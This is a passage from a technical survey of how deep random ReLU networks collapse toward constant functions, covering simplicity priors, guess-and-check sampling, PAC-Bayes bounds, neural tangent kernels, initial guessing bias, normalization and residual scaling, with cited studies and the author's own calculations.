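The irreversibility of merging carries over to ReLU networks. Once two inputs have the same values in some layer, no later layer can separate them, and each layer gives inputs that are still distinct another chance to merge. Fink considers the result consistent with earlier work by Mozeika, Li and Saad, who found that random ReLU networks compute only constant functions in the limit of infinite depth.

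Random ReLU networks collapse at a different rate and in a different way than Fink's random-gate model. ReLU units respond similarly to similar inputs, so the signals from different inputs converge gradually, long before they become identical. Random gates don't preserve similarity, so flipping one bit changes the output as often as replacing the whole input does. The average sensitivity in Fink's model is (k/2)(1 − 1/2^k)^(L−1) at depth L. For k = 7 and ten levels, this is 3.26, barely below the 3.5 of a uniformly random truth table, while a wide ReLU network with seven inputs and ten hidden layers has 0.90. The models also differ in how often they collapse to each of the two constants, since dead layers in a ReLU network without bias terms favor the constant 0. Fink suggests replacing the arbitrary gates with threshold functions, which are essentially perceptrons, to bring the model closer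 to neural networks.

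## What the prior predicts once it must fit data

A constant function cannot fit a training set that contains both labels, so fitting such data rules out the constants, however much prior probability they have. The quality of the network's predictions then depends on how the prior spreads its probability over the non-constant functions.

Let S be a training set of m inputs with their labels. Draw random networks, discard every one that gets a training label wrong, and keep the first that gets them all right. Researchers call this procedure guess and check. It draws a function f from the prior conditioned on the data:

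P(f | S) = P(f)/P(S) if f fits every label, and 0 otherwise

Here P(S) is the total prior probability of the functions that fit, which is also the chance that a single draw fits. Suppose that 99.9% of draws are constant. If we removed the constants from the prior and kept the other functions in the same proportions, guess and check would need about a thousandth as many draws, but it would return the same functions with the same probabilities.

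### The case for a useful bias

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued in 2018 that the prior of a ReLU network helps it generalise. They sampled Boolean functions of seven bits and found that the probability of a function has an upper limit that falls exponentially with its complexity:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + c)

K(f) measures how well a Lempel–Ziv algorithm (the kind used in zip files) compresses the truth table, and a and c are constants. If real data come mostly from simple functions, a prior of this kind gives high probability to the kind of function that produces them.

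*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues) gives a counting argument. With 64 of the 128 entries of a truth table as training data, 2^64 functions still fit. The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K, so nearly all of the 2^64 are complicated and do no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. A prior that falls like 2^(−K) cancels this growth, which makes the total prior probability roughly the same at each level of complexity. The training data can then determine which levels are most probable, because a function that errs on a fraction ε of all inputs matches the correct labels of m randomly chosen inputs with probability only (1 − ε)^m.

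The same group saw a weakness in the 2018 argument. The bias of a ReLU network hardly changes with the weight scale, so they couldn't weaken the bias this way and check that generalisation gets worse. They instead used tanh networks with ten layers of 40 units and raised σ_w from 1 to 8, which takes the networks into the chaotic regime. For each target function, they trained networks from 1,000 random starting points on 64 inputs, using a variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the training error.

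On simple targets, the network with σ_w = 1, whose prior is close to that of a ReLU network, made far fewer errors than the one with σ_w = 8. The σ_w = 8 prior still gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability, but that was too little to offset the number of complex ones. A learner that picked uniformly among all fitting functions did no better than chance. On very complex targets, the σ_w = 1 network lost its advantage and every learner did badly. Mingard and colleagues note that this must happen, because no learner beats any other when averaged over all possible targets. They also reproduced the main trends of the trained networks without any training, by multiplying the prior over complexity by the chance of fitting the data.

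To be useful in this sense, a prior must have a graded preference among non-constant functions. A prior with 99.9% of its mass on constant functions may or may not have one.

Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, proved that guess and check generalises for a different random object, a tree of AND and OR gates whose leaves are input bits or their negations. Let C be the smallest number of gates that compute the target function. A large random tree computes the target with probability at least ¼(8n)^(−C), so guess and check stops after about 4(8n)^C attempts or fewer. Now take any function that agrees with the target on at most a fraction 1/2 + ε of inputs. It passes a test on s random examples with probability at most (1/2 + ε)^s. The chance that any such function passes before the procedure stops is therefore at most of order

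(8n)^C (1/2 + ε)^s

and this is tiny when s is large compared with C ln(8n). No gradient descent is involved, and the trees can be much larger than the data would seem to justify.

Berchenko illustrates the theorem with black-and-white images of 784 pixels. He estimates that a million examples are enough for a target of about 350,000 gates, but he uses the base-ten logarithm of 784 where his proof needs the natural logarithm. With the natural logarithm, the bound guarantees 90% accuracy for targets of up to about 12,000 gates and better-than-chance accuracy for targets of up to about 79,000, which are still large circuits.

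The theorem does not carry over to very deep ReLU networks, though. The lower bound ¼(8n)^(−C) does not depend on the size of the tree, so a simple non-constant function keeps at least that much probability however large the tree grows. In a random ReLU network, the probability of every non-constant function goes to zero as depth grows. The prior's predictions after fitting data then depend on whether these probabilities all shrink by the same factor.

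### Without bias terms, the pattern fades

In the infinite-width limit, the prior's predictions after fitting data follow from the correlation map. We calculated the results in this part and the next two ourselves by iterating the recursions.

Without bias terms, the three-over-L law gives every pair of inputs that don't point in the same direction the same gap 1 − ρ between their final values at large L,

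δ = 9π²/(2L²)

If we scale the final values to variance 1, their covariance matrix approaches

(1 − δ) · (all ones) + δ · (identity)

The final value on each input is then the sum of a large part shared by all inputs and a small part, with variance δ, that is independent across inputs. This matrix does not depend on which inputs were similar.

Gaussian-process regression conditions such a vector on the training labels, written as numbers. With the matrix above, the prediction at any new input is

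(1 − δ)(y₁ + … + y_m) / (δ + m(1 − δ))

For small δ this is the mean training label. With labels of −1 and 1 in equal numbers, it is 0 everywhere.

Guess and check, which conditions only on the signs of the final values, gives a similar result. The shared part has to be small, or all the signs would agree. Given the value of the shared part, each new input independently gets output 1 with the same probability. If three of four training labels are 1, that probability averages 73%. On a balanced target, the sampled function is therefore right half the time.

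Convergence to this limit is slow. Ignoring logarithms, a pair that starts at angle θ₀ has angle 3π/(L + 3π/θ₀) after L layers, so its gap is smaller than δ by a fraction of about 6π/(θ₀L). Pairs that start closer together stay slightly closer than the others, and these small differences can add up over a large training set.

Two clusters of inputs show how this works. Suppose that inputs in the same cluster are 47.1° apart, inputs in different clusters are at right angles, and the label is 1 in one cluster and −1 in the other. The training set has m/2 examples from each. (A right-angle pair reaches 47.1° after four layers, so a single run of the map supplies both angles.) Let ρ_a and ρ_b be the correlations within and between the clusters after L layers, and define

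r = (ρ_a − ρ_b)/(1 − ρ_a)

This compares what two inputs share because they are in the same cluster with what separates them anyway. The regression prediction for a new input in the positive cluster is exactly

(mr/2) / (1 + mr/2)

The prediction should be 1, and it is 0 if the network has no information about the clusters. The value of r is 2.13 with no hidden layers, 0.52 with 10, 0.074 with 100 and 0.008 with 1,000. When the number of hidden layers L is large, r is about 8/L, so the prediction falls to one half at a depth of about four times the number of training examples. A network with 100 layers loses most of the pattern if it is trained on ten examples, but not if it is trained on a thousand.

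### With bias terms and gain below 1, the pattern survives

When the gain g is below 1 and there are bias terms, each layer multiplies the gap 1 − ρ by about g. The ReLU itself also shrinks the gap, by a further fraction of about 0.30√(1 − ρ), and this is the part that depends on the pair. But the gap falls exponentially, so these extra fractions become negligible after a few layers and their combined effect stays finite. For large L,

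1 − ρ_L ≈ g^L D(x, x′)

where D is a fixed positive number for each pair of inputs and is larger for pairs that started further apart. The differences between inputs become exponentially small, but all by the same factor.

That factor cancels from the predictions. Conditioning on the labels fixes the shared part and stretches the small remaining differences until they match the data. The stretched differences still follow D. With σ_w = σ_b = 1 and a signal size of 2 (a gain of 1/2), the ratio r for the two clusters falls from 2.13 to 1.11 after ten layers and then levels off at 1.10. Similar inputs still get similar predictions at any depth.

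With a gain above 1, the outcome is the same as without bias terms. At a gain of exactly 1, the angles of all pairs again converge to a common value, but the relative differences between them shrink as 1/√L instead of 1/L.

The table compares the cases for the two clusters. The accuracy columns give the chance that a network found by guess and check labels a new input correctly. The last column gives the number of bits needed to fit 100 labels, log₂(1/P(S)), which the next part explains.

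| Random network | Regression prediction, 100 examples | Accuracy, 10 examples | Accuracy, 100 examples | Cost of 100 labels in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias terms, L = 10 | 0.96 | 79% | 97% | 19 |
| No bias terms, L = 100 | 0.79 | 59% | 85% | 52 |
| No bias terms, L = 1,000 | 0.28 | 51% | 60% | 96 |
| Bias terms, gain 1/2, L = 10 | 0.98 | 86% | 98% | 17 |
| Bias terms, gain 1/2, L = 100 | 0.98 | 86% | 98% | 62 |

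The setting that collapses faster predicts better. With a gain of 1/2 and 100 layers, the chance that a random draw gives two given inputs different outputs is below 10^(−15), but the rare draws that fit the labels generalise as well as those of a ten-layer network. These results assume infinite width and exact arithmetic. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic would round away differences that small, and at finite width the random errors described earlier add noise to the pattern.

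Published results on very deep random networks mostly concern the collapse, not the pattern inside it. Berchenko proves that for activations with a finite slope at zero, small enough random weights make the zero signal a stable fixed point, and he credits Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2020) with a similar result for infinitely wide networks. He expects bias terms to change little, because the output loses its dependence on the input with or without them. That is right for the untrained network, but the two clusters suggest that bias terms matter a great deal for predictions after conditioning.

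He also conjectures that a network must start in this ordered state to generalise. His main support is a theorem in which a deep network found by guess and check behaves like a nearest-neighbour classifier: it gives a new input the label of a training example, with more similar examples more likely to be chosen. The theorem makes strong assumptions. The activation must be linear near zero, which ReLU is not, and the training inputs must be orthogonal and fewer than the input dimensions.

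The proof also has a doubtful step. In the proof, the new input's signal has some chance in each layer of landing next to a training example's signal, so in a deep enough network it almost surely does. That follows only if the chances don't fade with depth. In the linear layers the theorem assumes, they appear to fade, because the part of the new signal outside the span of the training signals shrinks from layer to layer, leaving a fixed mixture of several training signals.

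### The cost of fitting the labels

The probability P(S) of the training labels under the prior puts these effects on a common scale. PAC-Bayes bounds limit the error of a randomly drawn predictor by how much its distribution differs from a prior chosen before seeing the data. For random networks that fit all m labels, the bound on the error is roughly ln(1/P(S))/m.

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* contains an informal argument for this formula. Guess and check tries about 1/P(S) functions before finding one that fits, so it is like choosing from a list of 1/P(S) hypotheses. In classical learning theory, the number of examples a learner needs grows with the logarithm of the length of its list.

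A uniformly drawn truth table fits m labels with probability 2^(−m), which costs one bit per label, and the bound is useless. A collapsed prior pays two separate charges. Take a network without bias terms, deep enough to have lost the pattern, and a training set with as many ones as zeros. The cost in natural-log units is then about

ln L + m ln 2 + ½ ln m − 2.1

The ln L term reflects the prior mass that has moved to constant functions. It appears because the shared part of the final values must be within about √δ of zero, and √δ is proportional to 1/L. The m ln 2 term reflects the lost pattern and grows with each example, as it would for a uniformly drawn table. If the labels are unbalanced, this term is smaller per label but still proportional to m.

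When the bias terms are present and the gain is below 1, the mass lost to the constants adds a penalty of (L/2) ln(1/g), because the differences between final values shrink by a factor of g^(L/2). At a gain of 1/2, the penalty is half a bit per layer, and in the table it grows by 45 bits from 10 to 100 layers. The pattern is not lost, so there is no penalty proportional to the number of training examples, m. With 10,000 examples, those 45 bits would raise the bound on the error by only about 0.3 percentage points, whereas a lost pattern would make the bound worthless at any m.

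The bound can be much higher than the actual error when the training set is small. With a gain of 1/2, 100 layers and 100 examples, the bound is about 43%, while the sampled networks misclassify about 2% of new inputs. The prior's mass on constant functions makes the labels improbable, which raises the bound but doesn't make the predictions any worse.

*Deep lifts* contains a rigorous bound of the same general kind for finite networks. Madhow and Wang consider ReLU networks of width W and depth D whose weights and bias terms are uniform on an interval [−M, M], keep only those that fit n training points to a given precision, and draw one at random. They assume that some smaller network, of width w and depth d, computes the target to half that precision. The probability of a wrong prediction on a new input is then at most of order

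wdWD/n

up to logarithms and factors for the input and output dimensions. The proof starts from the small network and finds a whole region of large networks that compute nearly the same function. Continuous weights make this harder than discrete ones, because a single exact copy has probability zero, so the small network has to tolerate slight changes to all of its weights. The learner does not need to know w or d, and the bound holds for the smallest network that works.

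The bound grows in proportion to the full depth D, so extra layers do limited harm if the target is simple and data are plentiful. This linear growth resembles the penalty at a gain below 1, but the theorem doesn't divide the weights by the square root of the width, so the gain is WM²/6. With M at least 1, this exceeds 1 for any width above 6. At such gains, the infinite-width calculation gives a penalty of only ln L for the lost mass, and finite width adds a linear penalty of about L/(4N) once the depth exceeds the width. Both results are consistent with the theorem, which gives only an upper limit.

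Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to change k of the training labels by a bounded amount. The sampled network must fit the false labels too, and the error bound becomes of order W(wD + k)d/n. Their proof adds to the small network a component that produces a narrow spike at each corrupted point and barely changes the function elsewhere. If a fixed fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the error is at most of order Wε once n is large enough, so wrong labels do limited harm in a narrow network, but the guarantee is weak for a wide one.

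### Drawing networks until one fits

Researchers can also run guess and check as an experiment if the training set is small enough. This tests the *volume hypothesis*. As *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) states it, among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that don't, so almost any method of fitting the data will find a good one.

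Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023). They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 parameters, and drew every parameter uniformly from [−1, 1]. The tasks were to separate two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images after seeing between 2 and 32 examples. They showed that LeNet can fit the training examples perfectly and still misclassify 10,000 test images, but the networks found by guess and check did about as well as networks trained with SGD, and much better than linear models.

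Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that already fits its data can lower its training loss. Chiang and colleagues therefore normalised the weights of every layer and compared guess and check with SGD only within bands of similar loss. They noted that SGD would do much better without the bands, because most networks from guess and check have a high loss.

Teney and colleagues attribute the result to the architecture. They could replicate it with a different loss function, but not with an architecture they built to have no preference for simple functions. In their view, random ReLU networks compute simple functions, and simple functions that fit the data tend to generalise.

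Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and reached a different conclusion about SGD. Starting weights in the range [−1, 1] are so large that the loss becomes tiny as soon as the network fits the data, so the gradients vanish and training effectively stops. With 16 examples of the digits 0 and 7, SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy from these weights, and guess and check reached 82.8%. With a standard starting scale, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check barely changed. Starting SGD from networks that guess and check had already found raised their average accuracy from 82.5% to 95%.

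They then varied the size of three networks (LeNet, a fully connected network and a small residual network), using training sets of up to 32 images, half from each class. Widening the networks improved the accuracy of SGD but left the accuracy of guess and check almost unchanged, and it did not change the probability of fitting the data. The infinite-width theory predicts roughly this, since the prior stops depending on width when the network is shallow and its layers are wide.

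Depth had the opposite effect. Peleg and Hein deepened LeNet from one convolutional and one fully connected layer to two convolutional and three fully connected layers. This took it from one hidden layer to four and, on MNIST, from 198 parameters to 4,753. With each increase in depth, guess and check needed more draws and found less accurate networks. SGD also got worse or stayed the same. It could make up for the extra layers on the easy pair of digits, 0 and 7, but not on harder pairs such as 3 and 5. Because the effect appears even without an optimiser, Peleg and Hein attribute it to the architecture.

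Peleg and Hein interpret the falling probability of a fit as a sign that deeper networks compute more complex functions, but the collapse suggests the reverse. Their training sets are balanced, so the more prior probability constant and near-constant functions take up, the less is left for functions that put half the examples in each class. They note themselves that a bias toward constant predictions can make a random network fit a small training set less often than coin tosses would. Going from one hidden layer to four is enough for the collapse to matter, at least in fully connected networks. The lower accuracy also fits the calculation for two clusters, in which depth weakens the pattern most when examples are few. The experiment is not a clean test, because convolutional layers have their own biases and each step in depth also changed the number of parameters.

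Peleg and Hein suspect that guess and check would also benefit from depth if it had enough data, but they could not test this because the number of draws grows exponentially with the number of examples.

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko estimated how many parameter settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, instead of waiting for a network that fits. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics, which takes a random walk through the parameter settings and avoids accuracy combinations it has already visited often, until it visits all of them about equally. The more strongly it has to avoid a combination, the more parameter settings give that combination. The method works for training sets of 300 and 600 images, though some runs took more than three weeks.

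Their networks have weights of only −1 or 1 and no bias terms. They classify images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) into ten classes, with the same number of training examples per class. The deeper version has one extra convolutional layer. The table gives the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training data.

| Training images | MNIST, base | MNIST, deeper | Fashion-MNIST, base | Fashion-MNIST, deeper |
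|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 29.5% | 31.7% | 32.4% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 70.5% | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 72.9% | 67.3% | 65.6% |

Chance would be 10%, so networks without gradient training learn a great deal from balanced data. The extra layer helped slightly with 30 images and hurt slightly with 600. The calculation for two clusters would suggest the opposite, since there more data make up for depth. But the differences are at most four percentage points and come from one added layer, and convolution may matter more here than the change in depth.

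The gap between gradient-trained networks and typical fitting networks was much larger than the effect of depth, and it generally shrank as data grew. With 30 MNIST images, the base network trained with full-batch gradient descent was 30 points better than the typical fitting network. The gap fell to 17 points with 300 images and 13.5 with 600. Pakman and colleagues argue that this trend reconciles the earlier experiments, because Peleg and Hein used very few examples, where fitting networks vary widely and SGD finds unusually good ones, while studies that supported the volume hypothesis used more data. But for the deeper network on MNIST, the gap grew from 8 points with 300 images to nearly 13 with 600.

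## What depth does to networks trained by gradient descent

Gradient descent starts from one function drawn from the prior and changes it, whereas guess and check leaves the functions it draws unchanged. A network that starts nearly constant can still become accurate if training separates its outputs for different inputs.

### Accuracy after one epoch

In 2023 Jakub and Nica trained 45 fully connected ReLU networks, with between 2 and 50 hidden layers, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained each network ten times per dataset for one pass through the training data, using batches of 100 images and Adam, a common variant of SGD. They also predicted, from the layer widths alone, the final angle between two inputs that start at a right angle. Networks with a smaller predicted angle tended to have lower test accuracy. In a workshop version, *Network Degeneracy as an Indicator of Training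 Performance* (2023), they add that such networks also seem to train less consistently. They suggest using the prediction to discard poor architectures before training.

The published tables seem to list most of the accuracies next to the wrong layer widths. One row lists ten layers of ten units with 79,020 parameters, but such a network has 8,840, a count that appears two rows earlier. Every mismatched count we checked belongs to another network on the list. We therefore matched accuracies to architectures by parameter count, assuming that each accuracy belongs with the count in its row. The angles in the table come from iterating the finite-width rule for a typical network.

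| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Typical final angle | MNIST test accuracy (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 58° | 94% ± 0.4 |
| 20 | 50 | 14° | 92% ± 0.6 |
| 40 | 50 | 7° | 52% ± 14 |
| 50 | 50 | 5° | 24% ± 6 |
| 30 | 100 | 11° | 88% ± 5 |
| 30 | 30 | 7° | 79% ± 5 |
| 30 | 15 | 3° | 31% ± 13 |

Networks with 20 layers of 50 units are almost as accurate as those with two layers, but accuracy drops steeply as more layers are added. At 30 layers, using wider layers prevents most of this drop. On CIFAR-10, the five deepest networks all scored between 14% and 17%, where random guessing would give 10%.

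One epoch on MNIST is 600 updates, so the experiment measures how quickly a network starts to learn. It can't show whether the 50-layer network would catch up after 20 epochs. Test accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a network that can't fit its training data from one that fits it but generalises badly, although after 600 updates a failure to fit is much more likely.

The angle may not be the cause either. Deep, narrow networks merge inputs, but they also have unstable gradients, according to Hanin's result on derivatives. All 45 networks used the same default learning rate, which may suit shallow networks better than deep ones.

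### How training moves a very wide network

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how training moves a very wide network. For two inputs x and x′, it is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to all its parameters:

Θ(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩

A small gradient step that raises the output on x′ changes the output on x in proportion to the kernel Θ(x, x′). Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that, in the infinite-width limit, the kernel doesn't depend on the particular random weights and stays constant during training. Training with squared error then has an exact solution. The error on the m training examples splits into independent components, one for each eigenvector of the m × m kernel matrix, and a component with eigenvalue λ shrinks like e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is time.

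In *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019) used this solution to distinguish two ways a deep network can fail.

- The network may be hard to train. The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate to about 2/λ_max, so the slowest component needs a number of steps proportional to the condition number κ = λ_max/λ_min.
- The network may fit its training data but fail to generalise. After full training, the average prediction on a new input is Θ(new, train) Θ(train, train)^(−1) y, where y is the vector of training labels. If this hardly depends on the new input, the network has learned nothing that it can use elsewhere.

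For tanh-like units, the two failures occur in opposite regimes. In the ordered regime, κ grows exponentially with depth, but predictions still depend on the input. In the chaotic regime, κ approaches 1, so training is easy, but predictions on new inputs shrink exponentially to zero. In 2019 Xiao and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using 400 combinations of depth and weight scale. Deep in the chaotic regime, every network reached perfect accuracy on the training set and about 10% on the test set. In the ordered regime, training accuracy fell with depth, but generalisation improved.

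### ReLU networks without bias terms train but forget the pattern

The three-over-L law gives the kernel of a deep ReLU network without bias terms. With σ_w² = 2 and inputs scaled to signal size 1, each layer updates the kernel for two inputs by

Θ_new = ρ_new + (1 − θ/π) Θ

For an input paired with itself, θ = 0 and ρ = 1, so the kernel grows by 1 per layer and is about L at depth L. For two different inputs, ρ approaches 1 and θ/π is about 3/L. A kernel that grows like cL then has to satisfy c = 1 − 3c, so c = 1/4. After division by L, the kernel matrix approaches

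¼ · (all ones) + ¾ · (identity)

Its condition number is (m + 3)/3, the value Xiao and colleagues report for ReLU networks with this weight scale. For 100 examples it is about 34, whatever the depth. In the infinite-width limit, a ReLU network without bias terms therefore stays trainable even when its initial function is almost constant. Its outputs on two inputs become almost identical, but the gradients of those outputs do not, because many small differences in which units are active add up over the layers.

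The limiting prediction, however, is

(y₁ + … + y_m)/(m + 3)

for every new input. With labels of −1 and 1, its sign is a majority vote of the training labels. Xiao and colleagues found that the part of the prediction that depends on the input decays like 1/L. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Deep Residual Networks Generalize Better than Deep Feedforward Networks?*, reached the same conclusion. At infinite depth, the kernel of a plain ReLU network can fit any training set, but no finite number of examples lets it generalise.

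To compare training with sampling from the prior, we iterated the kernel update for the two clusters from the previous section. At large L, the ratio r, which measures how much of the cluster pattern remains, is about 4/(3L) for the tangent kernel and 8/L for the prior. The table gives the average prediction for a new input from the positive cluster after 100 training examples, where the correct answer is 1.

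| Hidden layers L | Gaussian-process regression with the prior | Gradient descent, fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.06 |

In this limit, gradient descent loses the pattern at a shallower depth than conditioning the prior does. With gradient descent, the prediction falls to one half when the depth is about two thirds of the number of examples. With conditioning, this happens when the depth is four times the number of examples.

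Bias terms with a gain below 1 lead to the opposite failure. By our calculation, the fully trained prediction for the two clusters is about 0.96 at any large depth, so the pattern survives. But the gap between the kernel's diagonal and off-diagonal entries shrinks in proportion to the angle between inputs, which is about g^(L/2). With a gain of 1/2 and 100 layers, the condition number is above 10^15. Gradient descent would need too many steps to be practical, and rounding errors would hide the gap anyway. Guess and check is also impractical at this depth, since it would need about 2^62 draws for the same network.

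These results hold for infinite width and, as with the angles, the approximation often gets worse with depth (*Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, 2022). According to *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025), the kernel is highly random when depth is large relative to width, and researchers still do not fully understand how depth affects generalisation even in infinitely wide networks. Real networks also change their kernel during training, which can help them learn a pattern that the initial kernel barely contains. The theory is therefore better evidence about the start of training than about its outcome.

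### Networks that start by guessing one class

Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, studied the collapse as a problem for classifiers. They asked what fraction G of a dataset an untrained network assigns to a given class. For networks with two output units, no bias terms and Gaussian inputs, they computed the distribution of G over random weights in the infinite-width limit. This distribution depends only on the variance ratio γ, which is the variance over weights of an output unit's mean across the dataset, divided by the variance of its output across the dataset for fixed weights.

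In terms of the correlation map, γ = ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the final correlation of two inputs drawn at random. High-dimensional Gaussian inputs start nearly at right angles, so the earlier sequence of correlations gives γ at every depth. The fraction G is distributed like Φ(√γ Z), where Z is a standard Gaussian and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. When γ = 1, G is uniform between 0 and 1. For larger γ, its most likely values are near 0 and 1. We calculated how often a network puts more than 95% of its inputs in one class:

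| Hidden layers L | γ | Networks with more than 95% of inputs in one class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.47 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 2.8 | 32% |
| 10 | 6.8 | 53% |
| 100 | about 280 | 92% |

The value for 100 layers is well above the 72% that the earlier bound guaranteed for bit strings. As L grows, γ goes to infinity. Francazi and colleagues proved that half of the networks then assign every input to one class, and the other half assign every input to the other class.

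They also proved that, for centred Gaussian inputs and one hidden layer, the bias appears exactly when a unit's mean activation over the data is nonzero. Depth amplifies the bias but can't create it. A linear network has none, and shifting the ReLU so that its mean output is zero removes it. Max pooling, which replaces a group of units with their largest value, strengthens the bias, as do inputs that are not centred on zero.

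The bias limits accuracy until training removes it. If a dataset has N_C equally common classes, the accuracy is at most

1 − (max G − 1/N_C)

where max G is the fraction of inputs in the most frequently predicted class. A network that puts 95% of a balanced two-class dataset in one class therefore has an accuracy of at most 55%.

In 2023 Francazi and colleagues trained an MLP-mixer (an image network built mostly from fully connected layers) to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. They kept the architecture fixed and varied the initial bias by shifting the inputs. Training removed the bias in all the runs they describe, but took longer when the bias was stronger. ResNets (networks with residual connections) and Vision Transformers gave similar results, and with a strong bias, convergence could become extremely slow. The shifted inputs may also have slowed training in other ways, so the experiment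 doesn't isolate the effect of the initial bias.

The tangent kernel explains why the bias can disappear early in training. When a network gives every input the same wrong output, its error lies along the all-ones vector, which is the kernel's eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. In a deep ReLU network without bias terms, trained on m inputs, this error shrinks (m + 3)/3 times as fast as the others. However, the same eigenvalue limits the learning rate, so the network has to learn everything else more slowly.

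Later work supports this account. Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2025) report in *Where You Place the Norm Matters* that Bassi and colleagues (2026) linked the initial bias to gradient stability. In some networks without normalization layers, the bias can coexist with stable gradients at the edge of chaos, and training removes the bias early. A network can thus be nearly constant at initialization and still train well.

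In their 2025 paper, Francazi and colleagues also trained many copies of a network with one hidden layer on a balanced synthetic dataset and grouped the copies by their initial G. Copies that started with balanced guesses learned both classes at similar speeds. Copies that started with lopsided guesses had an accuracy gap between the classes that lasted through the early phase of training, as if the dataset had been unbalanced. Researchers who choose settings from short training runs may therefore pick ones that only suit the class the network happened to favour.

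The loss function can also prevent recovery. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth (2025), in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, tested Blurry loss and Piecewise-zero loss, which were designed to tolerate wrong labels. Both can become unable to steer training when the initial bias is strong.

### Normalization

Batch normalization subtracts each unit's mean over a batch of inputs and divides by its standard deviation. This keeps the variance over inputs constant, whereas in a plain ReLU network it shrinks with depth. Layer normalization instead uses the mean and standard deviation over all units in a layer, separately for each input. Francazi and colleagues proved in 2025 that the effect of normalization depends on its type and on whether it comes before or after the ReLU.

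| Normalization | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | Some bias, which does not grow with depth | No systematic bias |
| Layer normalization | Bias grows with depth, as without normalization | No systematic bias |

The correlation map explains all four cases. Batch normalization before the ReLU brings the average correlation between random inputs back to 0 in every layer, and the next ReLU raises it to 0.318. The network is therefore about as biased at any depth as one with a single hidden layer, where γ = 0.47.

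Layer normalization before the ReLU has no such effect. In a wide random layer the values average to zero over the units, so subtracting their mean changes nothing, and dividing by the standard deviation only rescales the signal, which leaves angles unchanged. Either type of normalization, when placed after the ReLU, subtracts the positive mean that random inputs share, which removes the source of the collapse.

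Francazi and colleagues point out that layer normalization is equivalent at initialization to RMSNorm, a version that only rescales and takes less computation. This equivalence holds when the normalization comes before the ReLU. After the ReLU, the mean over the layer is positive and RMSNorm would not remove it, so RMSNorm placed there should not prevent the collapse.

Removing the collapse this way makes the network much more sensitive. With layer normalization after the ReLU, the map becomes the centred one from the section on the correlation map, whose slope at ρ = 1 is 1/(1 − 1/π), or about 1.47. Small differences between inputs, measured by 1 − ρ, then grow by up to 47% per layer. By our calculation, flipping one of 784 input bits changes the output of a ten-layer network about 13% of the time, compared with 2.1% for a plain network. The network is now in a chaotic regime, where very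 deep networks train easily but generalise badly, so balanced initial guesses do not guarantee good generalisation.

At moderate depth, moving batch normalization from before the ReLU to after it can help. Francazi and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9, a residual network with nine layers. The bias fell sooner and training converged faster. Test performance still differed even where the training curves later overlapped. The experiment used only one small architecture and one dataset.

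### Skip connections and reshaped activations

If every layer moves the correlation the same fraction of the way toward the plain map's value, skip (residual) connections slow the collapse by only a constant factor. To stop the collapse, the steps must get smaller as the network gets deeper.

Huang and colleagues analyse such a network. They multiply the output of each layer's branch (the part that the skip connection bypasses) by a factor α before adding it. In the infinite-width limit, the correlation between two inputs changes from ρ to

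(ρ + α² ρ′)/(1 + α²)

where ρ′ is the value from the plain map. They let α equal L raised to a power between −1 and −1/2. With α² = 1/L, the L small steps together amount to a fixed total change, however large L is. We calculated that a pair at a right angle then ends at a correlation of about 0.25, lower than the 0.318 that a single plain layer produces, and gets different outputs 42% of the time. With α = 1/L, the total change goes to zero. The tangent kernel of this network still depends on its inputs at infinite depth, so the network can still generalise.

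Xiao and colleagues report that skip connections without this scaling make the entries of the tangent kernel grow exponentially with depth, so gradients explode, while the kernel's condition number behaves as it does in networks without skip connections.

A third remedy changes the activation function. Jakub and Nica credit the general idea to Martens and colleagues (2021). Li, Nica and Roy (2022) applied it with a "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a slope a instead of setting them to zero. They made a depend on the depth of the network and showed that the angle between two inputs can then stay away from zero. Splitting the function into a linear part and a multiple of |z| gives its correlation map:

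ρ_new = ρ + [(1 − a)²/(1 + a²)] · (sin θ − θ cos θ)/π

The plain ReLU has a = 0, so the factor in square brackets is 1. At a = 1, the function is linear and the factor is 0, so the correlation never changes. If 1 − a shrinks like 1/√L, the factor shrinks like 1/L and the total change again stays bounded. For example, with a = 0.9 the factor is 0.0055, and 100 layers raise the correlation between two perpendicular inputs from 0 to only about 0.15.

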